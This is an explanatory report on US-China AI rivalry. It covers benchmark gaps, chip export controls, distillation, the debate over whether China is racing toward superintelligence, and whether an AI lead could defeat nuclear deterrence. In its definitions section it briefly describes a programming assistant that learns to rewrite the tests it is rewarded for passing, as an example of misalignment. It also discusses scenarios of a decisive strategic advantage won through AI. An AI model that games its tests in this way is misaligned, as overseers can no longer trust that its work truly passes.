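# US–China AI Competition, Loss of Control and the Balance of Power

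## What are the United States and China competing over in AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI are some months behind. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China. The rivalry raises two worries. The first is that each country, afraid of what the other could do with a lead, will rush and cause a catastrophic accident. The second is what would happen to a country's power if it lost control of its own AI systems and its rival did not.

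### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In July 2026, the two highest-rated models on one independent index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, such as a single system that could stand in for both an accountant and a patent lawyer. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work, such as a system that could out-think the whole staff of a national laboratory. Officials sometimes use the word much more loosely. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, now calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips.

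Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might reward a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the assistant might learn to rewrite the tests. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Researchers measure the compute behind a model by counting the arithmetic operations in its training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, at about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth as much. (Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.)

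Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. One example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Diffusion is the spread of AI methods and models from the leader to others by publication, copying, hiring or theft. For example, an engineer who leaves a leading laboratory for a rival can bring knowledge of what worked.

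### Three contests

Talk of an "AI race" usually runs together three contests, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

The best-known contest is to build the most capable AI models. The most ambitious goal would be AGI or superintelligence, though observers disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing either.

A second contest is to spread AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals and offices. A cheap model a few months old may be good enough for this, and success depends on how many firms use it. China has strengths here. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the US rate. This is only a rough proxy of AI adoption, since many factory robots use little AI.

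The two countries are also competing over military uses of AI, such as sorting satellite images, steering drones and breaking into an enemy's computers. Secrecy hides who is ahead, but a model doesn't have to be the most advanced to be useful for these tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

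All three contests depend on the same chips, so a government that tries to hold a rival back in one tends to hold it back in the others too. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim of US controls as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes.

### Who leads, and by how much

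According to Epoch, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch measures the lag between Chinese and American models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. On any given day, the lag is the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model is on that day. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, a difference of more than one point. The lag for a Chinese model at Qwen3-Max's level is therefore counted from o3's release in April 2025, and by December 2025 it was about eight months.

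The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a single measurement depends a good deal on when it is taken between releases. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes the score of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model.

Epoch's country comparison stops at the end of 2025. For 2026, the nearest substitute is the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. That gap has shrunk, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's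 Ergo 177 days behind. On published scores, China ended 2026 some three or four months behind the United States. If anything, this comparison overstates China's lag, because a few Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, are closed.

There are better reasons to think the true lead is larger than this. One is that developers can see the questions in public benchmarks and train towards them, on purpose or by accident. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. If a similar ratio held at the end of 2026, a gap of three or four months on public tests would correspond to roughly five to seven months on private ones, but nobody has measured this.

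Companies also choose which tests they publish. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose for the model's launch and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but the independent index ranked it below both. SPAR (2026), a research project, checked 194 published scores against independent ones and found that laboratories' own figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric.

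Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The gap in scores doesn't measure how far apart the models are in time, because the last few points on a nearly solved test may take many months to gain, and all good models score near the top whatever their real differences. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, dealt with this by splitting the years since 2022 into eras and judging each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

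All of these benchmark comparisons measure the time between public releases, so none of them can account for unreleased models. A company that spends months testing a model before release, or keeps it for its own researchers, is further ahead than its public products suggest. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the comparisons understate the American lead, and outsiders have no good way to find out by how much.

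### Chips, electricity, talent and money

The American advantage is greatest in chips and money. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most developers want, and factories in Taiwan make them. Stanford puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures exclude state funding, which is large in China but not plausibly large enough to make the totals equal. In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and it has paid for much of the effort, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

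China leads in energy infrastructure, according to the same Stanford index. This advantage is limited for now, because electricity is of little use to AI developers who cannot get the chips they need. It would matter far more if China's own chips became good enough, or if American data centres ran short of power.

The figures on talent are harder to interpret. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but this doesn't directly measure how many are already there. China accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of its AI publications, which shows a very large research base, though a count of filings doesn't measure their quality.

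Chinese models lag American ones by only a few months despite the 23-to-one ratio. This may be partly because Chinese companies have learned to build good models with less. But they have also rented and smuggled American chips, and trained their own models on the output of American models. Washington and the American laboratories spent the autumn of 2026 trying to stop both practices.

### The chip export controls

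The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as described in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The rule defined these chips by their processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. According to a later CSIS study, *Where the Chips Fall*, the reasoning was that AI capability comes from powerful chips networked together in large numbers. The plan was to restrict only the most advanced chips and leave the rest of the trade alone.

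Export thresholds for chips encourage companies to sell chips just below them or find ways around them. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed the thresholds, required notice of some sales of chips just under them, and extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in the restricted countries, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide system of tiers for chip sales and new controls on the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

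Policy then loosened for a while. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total processing power sold could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and the buyer could not be military. BIS also required a qualified outside laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States.

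A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences for restricted chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the chips were going. The guidance did not cover a Malaysian company that owned the chips and sold computing time. The success of Kimi K3 that summer drew attention to the practice, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping it by August.

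The rule that followed took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading its chips across networked sites.

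Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists a further exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

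Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is Moonshot's own worst-case forecast, and it is known only second-hand. Going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to China's average lag, as Epoch measures it, if each new model caught up to the same point as before and no other Chinese company released comparable models in the meantime.

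Smuggling weakens the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from public trade data, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The likely reason is that China logs where a machine was made and Taiwan logs where it was first sent, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. These figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the article argues that only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but much weaker evidence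 for the exact total, which rests on private data. The article also notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains much of the stronger model's ability without its developer repeating all the expensive work behind it. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small versions that are cheap to run. The practice is disputed when a company distills a rival's model without permission.

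Distillation is a problem for American policy because it partly substitutes for chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the export controls, since developers there can draw on capabilities that their rivals have already paid for. OpenAI and Anthropic have been building safeguards against it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that by late November Chinese developers were simultaneously losing both methods they had long relied on.

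American companies trained their own models on huge amounts of text without its authors' permission, so their complaint about distillation is stronger on contractual grounds than on principle. The benefits of distillation are also easy to overstate. A developer still needs compute and skilled engineers to turn a rival's answers into a good model, and copying answers does not by itself produce a model better than the one that generated them.

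The two sides mainly disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Z.AI offers some early evidence for each view. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. China's lag should widen noticeably during 2027 if its progress has depended mostly on distillation, but it may hardly change if designs like GLM-5.4's are as good as Z.AI says.

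## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive has set out a roadmap to it. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build it. Some observers interpret these facts as a race between the two states that only one can win. Others see the race as mainly an American account of events, which could become true if Chinese leaders came to believe it.

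Whether China is racing to build superintelligence affects how much risk seems worth taking. An American developer who believes China is racing has a reason to skip a safety test that would take two months. If the developer skips the test and China isn't racing, the developer has taken an unnecessary risk and may have given China a reason to start.

### The case that both countries are racing

The bluntest official American call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX rating" for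 AI supplies, the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The report, which all 12 commissioners approved, defined AGI as AI that beats the best human minds at everything, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind this recommendation "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). In the report's introduction, the commissioners list AI among several industries that Beijing subsidises, along with aviation, batteries and robotics. This is industrial policy, which a country can pursue without racing to build AGI.

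This fear persists among American developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. The education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

Alibaba supplies better evidence about China itself. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten, and named AGI as its main long-term goal, according to Alizila's *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure*. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech about what comes after AGI, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* carries in English. Wu described three stages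 on the way to superintelligence:

- Models learn from the text that people have written, until they can reason and hold a conversation.
- Models use tools to carry out long tasks for people. Wu placed the industry at this stage in 2025.
- Models learn directly from raw data about the physical world and improve their own training and design. Wu expected them to surpass people at this stage.

Alibaba's plans had grown by September 2026. In a press release (LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026)), the company set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, about the output of 20 typical nuclear reactors. It projected that its coming models would have five to ten trillion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. It also reported progress on "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves AI. It said its Qwen3.8-Max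 model ran 33 automated rounds of experiments over a month and raised its own score on an independent index from 40 to 45. If that description is right, this is a small version of Wu's third stage. In an accompanying speech, Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work (Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026)).

Alibaba's capital spending reached 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to *阿里巴巴集团AI的两种生意* ("Alibaba's two AI businesses"), a Chinese summary of its accounts by 数码速览 (2026). At that pace it would spend about 270 billion yuan in a year, roughly twice the yearly average in the original plan, though the figure covers more than AI. But Wu told investors that, at current profit margins, the spending on AI computing would pay for itself within three years. That would give Alibaba a commercial reason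 to build data centres even if superintelligence never arrives. Its roadmap is therefore good evidence of the company's own aims but weak evidence of Beijing's.

The Chinese government has been far vaguer. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that Americans underrate this effort because they look only for large language models like their own. They write that the Chinese state is funding several routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain, systems that link brains to computers, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. This seriously challenges the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but it is weaker evidence of a race, since a government in a hurry would probably not spread its money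 over so many long-term bets.

### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the fullest case for the second reading. In his 2026 book chapter "The most dangerous fiction", he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that the two countries compete in AI, but considers it a fiction that China is racing for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the chapter's conclusion and largely agree with it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

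Writing earlier in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think today's methods are a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project and concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies.

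China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, supports them. Yi-Ling Liu, a journalist and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that made countries richer over decades. Even the phrase in the Five-Year Plan is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasts China's approach with an American obsession with AGI. Its author, Kyle Chan, names the other races as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

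Liu also argues that Chinese companies talk about AGI but invest a fraction of what American ones do. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison works for start-ups but less well for Alibaba, whose three-year budget was four times Microsoft's investment.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, blames American policy for much of the contest. He recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* how researchers who worried about anyone misusing powerful AI came to see chips as what to control. Around 2021 and 2022, officials narrowed this worry to China. They restricted chips on the theory that whoever reached AGI first would win, which Triolo considers speculative. He also says the companies building China's best models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the military.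 He offers little evidence for this, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

Triolo calls the idea of a race a self-fulfilling prophecy. American officials say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, and they restrict chips accordingly. Chinese officials hear this, see the restrictions and conclude that the United States wants to lock them out. If either government then thinks the other is close to AGI, it may direct its best chips to one or two companies, which would start a real race. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China could feel compelled to join in.

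The later steps of this argument are plausible, but Triolo probably overstates how much American policy has driven what China has done so far. Beijing set its goal of leading the world in chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls made an existing goal more urgent.

### Who gains from a foreign threat?

Rendall and colleagues offer a possible reason the story spread, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder on past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. AI developers fit the description. They know more than officials do about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, so officials struggle to check their warnings. If the warnings persuade officials, the developers get contracts and lighter regulation, while everybody bears the harms.

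Liu's article gives many examples, drawing on "When the chips are down", a 2026 paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill on AI safety testing because it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for, among other things, looser copyright rules on training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms".

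However, some companies with privileged information benefit from downplaying the threat. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and has called the export controls "misguided". It would be inconsistent to discount OpenAI's warnings because of its interests but accept Nvidia's reassurances at face value.

The best-known case of threat inflation is the Cold War "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget and gave lower estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but the United States had been ahead all along. In September 1961, after the first spy satellites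 had sent back photographs, a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25.

Some of this resembles the Cold War, when experts with a stake in the matter warned of a danger that the public couldn't check, and politicians found the warning useful. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A Chinese executive who promises superintelligence to investors and cloud customers helps American hawks in the same way.

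But the missile gap was an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles, which satellite photographs could correct. Outsiders already know roughly how good China's published models are, because anyone can download most of them, and Americans usually claim that China might catch up, not that it is ahead. The present dispute is about what Chinese leaders intend. Photographs can't show that, so an exaggeration could last much longer than the missile gap did.

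Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The false alarm over the missile gap is worrying mainly because it helped to start an arms race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it was already ahead. The Soviet Union built up in turn, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders also had other reasons for their buildup, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

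### Evidence that would tell the two readings apart

A state racing to build superintelligence, unlike one that mainly wanted a richer economy, would hide its best systems, refuse to sell useful technology to its rival, take control of its laboratories and pool its compute in one project. The Chinese government has done little of this so far, and the American government's behaviour is too inconsistent to fit either aim well.

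A country preparing to fight a war with AI has reason to keep its best systems secret, since a third country that receives them might leak them (AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*). China's leading developers make most of their models open-weight, with their government's encouragement. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, and Triolo expects them to withhold their strongest systems from the public. By this measure, the United States looks more like it is racing than China does. But commercial motives could also explain the difference, since a company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, while a company that is ahead has reason to keep its model private. China could also release open models while running a secret military programme. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has yet approached the secrecy of the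 nuclear arms race.

On the American side, chip exports are the hardest fact to reconcile with the first reading. In January 2026, Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which it should not have done if chips decide who reaches superintelligence and superintelligence decides who dominates. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced.

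Some of Trump's advisers had a different goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from withholding chips to exporting an "American AI technology stack". Sacks also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, so even a government that was racing might sell China some chips. The rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, was a move back towards restriction. China gives its models to anyone, including Americans. It has cut off exports of critical minerals, but Triolo describes this as retaliation for American controls.

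Neither government runs its country's leading laboratories. Beijing could take charge of a Chinese company more easily than Washington could an American one, so private ownership is less reassuring in China. But China has recently been loosening its control, and in April 2025 it passed a law promising private businesses stronger rights. In the United States, much of the influence runs from the companies to the government. Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investing, and Michael Kratsios, another senior Trump appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI, a defence contractor.

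The distribution of compute is probably the most informative test of whether a country is racing to build superintelligence, particularly for China. American companies have enough chips for several of them to train frontier models at once. Chinese companies have far fewer, split among about a dozen major developers. If the Chinese government badly wanted superintelligence, it would gain a great deal by pooling those chips, but Liu reports no concerted move to do so. Alibaba's own AI chips go to more than 650 customers in industries such as cars, finance and energy, as we would expect if the policy were to spread AI through the economy.

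This restraint may not last. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale makes little sense for Chinese laboratories while they are short of chips and capital. If those shortages are the main reason for the restraint, better Chinese chips could weaken it. In early 2027, Alibaba plans to start mass-producing a processor three times as powerful as its last one. If the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves China's AI data centres, began to reserve the best chips for one or two developers, that would be strong evidence that China had started to race.

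## Could a lead in AI overturn the balance of power?

A lead in AI could make a country richer, better informed and stronger in a conventional war. But it probably wouldn't enable the United States or China to conquer the other, because both have nuclear weapons that would be very hard to neutralise. The case for a more dramatic outcome depends on AI speeding up its own development so much that a lead of a few months amounts to years or decades of progress.

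### How a lead is supposed to become dominance

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's standard was "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis. That requires much more than being the strongest country. The United States has been the strongest for decades but could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

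People who want the United States to race usually describe the goal in other words. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei of "robust military superiority". CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls for "decisive technical superiority over China". The argument that a lead in AI could achieve this has four steps:

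1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. This assumes that a shortage of skilled researchers holds progress back more than a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take.
2. Those systems build better systems, which build better ones again, and the leader pulls away. This assumes that improvements don't become too hard to find and that the rival can't copy them.
3. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons, break into computers and expand its economy. This assumes that factories, armies and officials can act on the AI's ideas quickly.
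4. The leader forces other countries to obey. This assumes that they can't deter it, and that they don't act while they still can.

The first two steps have serious supporters. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, concluded that if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". Rendall and colleagues quote them and cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI researchers are well placed to judge the first step, but they have no special knowledge of how fast shipyards could build or drug trials could finish.

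An example with invented numbers shows how the feedback is supposed to work. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. Over the next four months, it makes 40 months of progress at the old pace. Then the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in ability is now ten times as large.

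The leader therefore has to use its four-month lead to achieve something lasting, or have an advantage, such as more chips, that could keep the rival from speeding up as much. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. If automated research needs a lot of compute, American systems could run about five times as many experiments as Chinese ones, and the US lead in months would grow as well.

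Bostrom put great weight on speed for this reason. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to make that jump at the same time, and the first could act before anyone else caught up. If it took years, several projects would probably be making the jump at once.

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the two main accounts of what the leader would gain. In one, a "wonder weapon" overwhelms an enemy's cyber defences and command systems, and in the other, a surge in science and industry makes the leader far richer. Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army in weeks. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues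 (2026), adds a less obvious gain in a government's ability to understand events and adapt to them.

However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and winning the 2003 war did not give the United States control of the country. Mateusz uses Iraq, Vietnam and Afghanistan to argue that even a huge advantage in power may not let a country impose its will without sacrifices it is unwilling to make. This is a good objection to the idea that superiority automatically brings control. It is less reassuring if a leader is willing to inflict enormous harm or has AI that could run an occupation.

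### Why nuclear deterrents would probably survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the fourth step, in an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy the cities of a country that is beating it on the battlefield. North Korea has a population 7% the size of America's and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

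To change this, AI would have to help the leading country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched or stop nearly all of them in flight.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system couldn't give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success, because the information needed to make one would not exist. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys or moving submarines into inland waters, such as Lake Qinghai in China. It could guard against hacking by isolating its launch systems from outside networks and authenticating orders with printed tables of random codes.

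A near-perfect missile defence looks even harder to achieve. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or overwhelm the defence with decoys. It can also avoid missiles by smuggling a small bomb across a border, as traffickers do with drugs, or sending one into a port on an underwater drone. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

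Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will accept more risk than one that wants a concession. Even a vast AI-driven economy would therefore give the country ahead in AI little power to coerce a nuclear state on the issues it cares about most.

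Fearon's argument against conquest is strong, but it allows for large changes in power. He accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory, and that a country able to disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own would have a great advantage in conventional fighting, at least temporarily. Such an advantage could decide a war over Taiwan. His argument also applies only to states whose weapons are well protected, and a government might be slow to adopt the countermeasures he lists.

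A state can also lose its place in the world without being conquered. Nuclear weapons protect well against invasion, but they can't stop an economy from becoming irrelevant. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. It defines this as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.

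Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how people could defeat them. Nobody can rule this out, but the same argument would support almost any claim about superintelligence, so governments can't use it to tell likely dangers from remote ones. The limits Fearon describes, from physics, randomness and missing information, are a better guide for AI that is only somewhat beyond human ability.

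### Delays, theft and the importance of adoption

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the best historical test of whether a short lead in a revolutionary weapon brings dominance. In 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States, which had only about 50 atomic bombs at the time, responded by flying in supplies. CNAS, which favors superiority, concedes that the American nuclear advantage was short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate.

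AI would face similar delays in production. As Fearon points out, a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, parts, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. If both countries took two years to field the swarm, a four-month lead in AI would produce a four-month lead in drones.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that non-nuclear military power will depend on drone factories, AI, battlefield data and the ability to organise all three. China is ahead in drone production. Its manufacturers were expected to make between 8 million and 15 million drones in 2026, while an American military plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. Many of the Chinese drones are civilian, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but China could convert some of its civilian drone factories to military production in a war. Ferguson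 thinks China is the country most likely to gain from this kind of warfare, although it has not fought a war since 1979 and has little battlefield data of its own.

Robots that build factories could shorten these delays. But somebody has to build the first of those robots, and China already installs industrial robots much faster than the United States.

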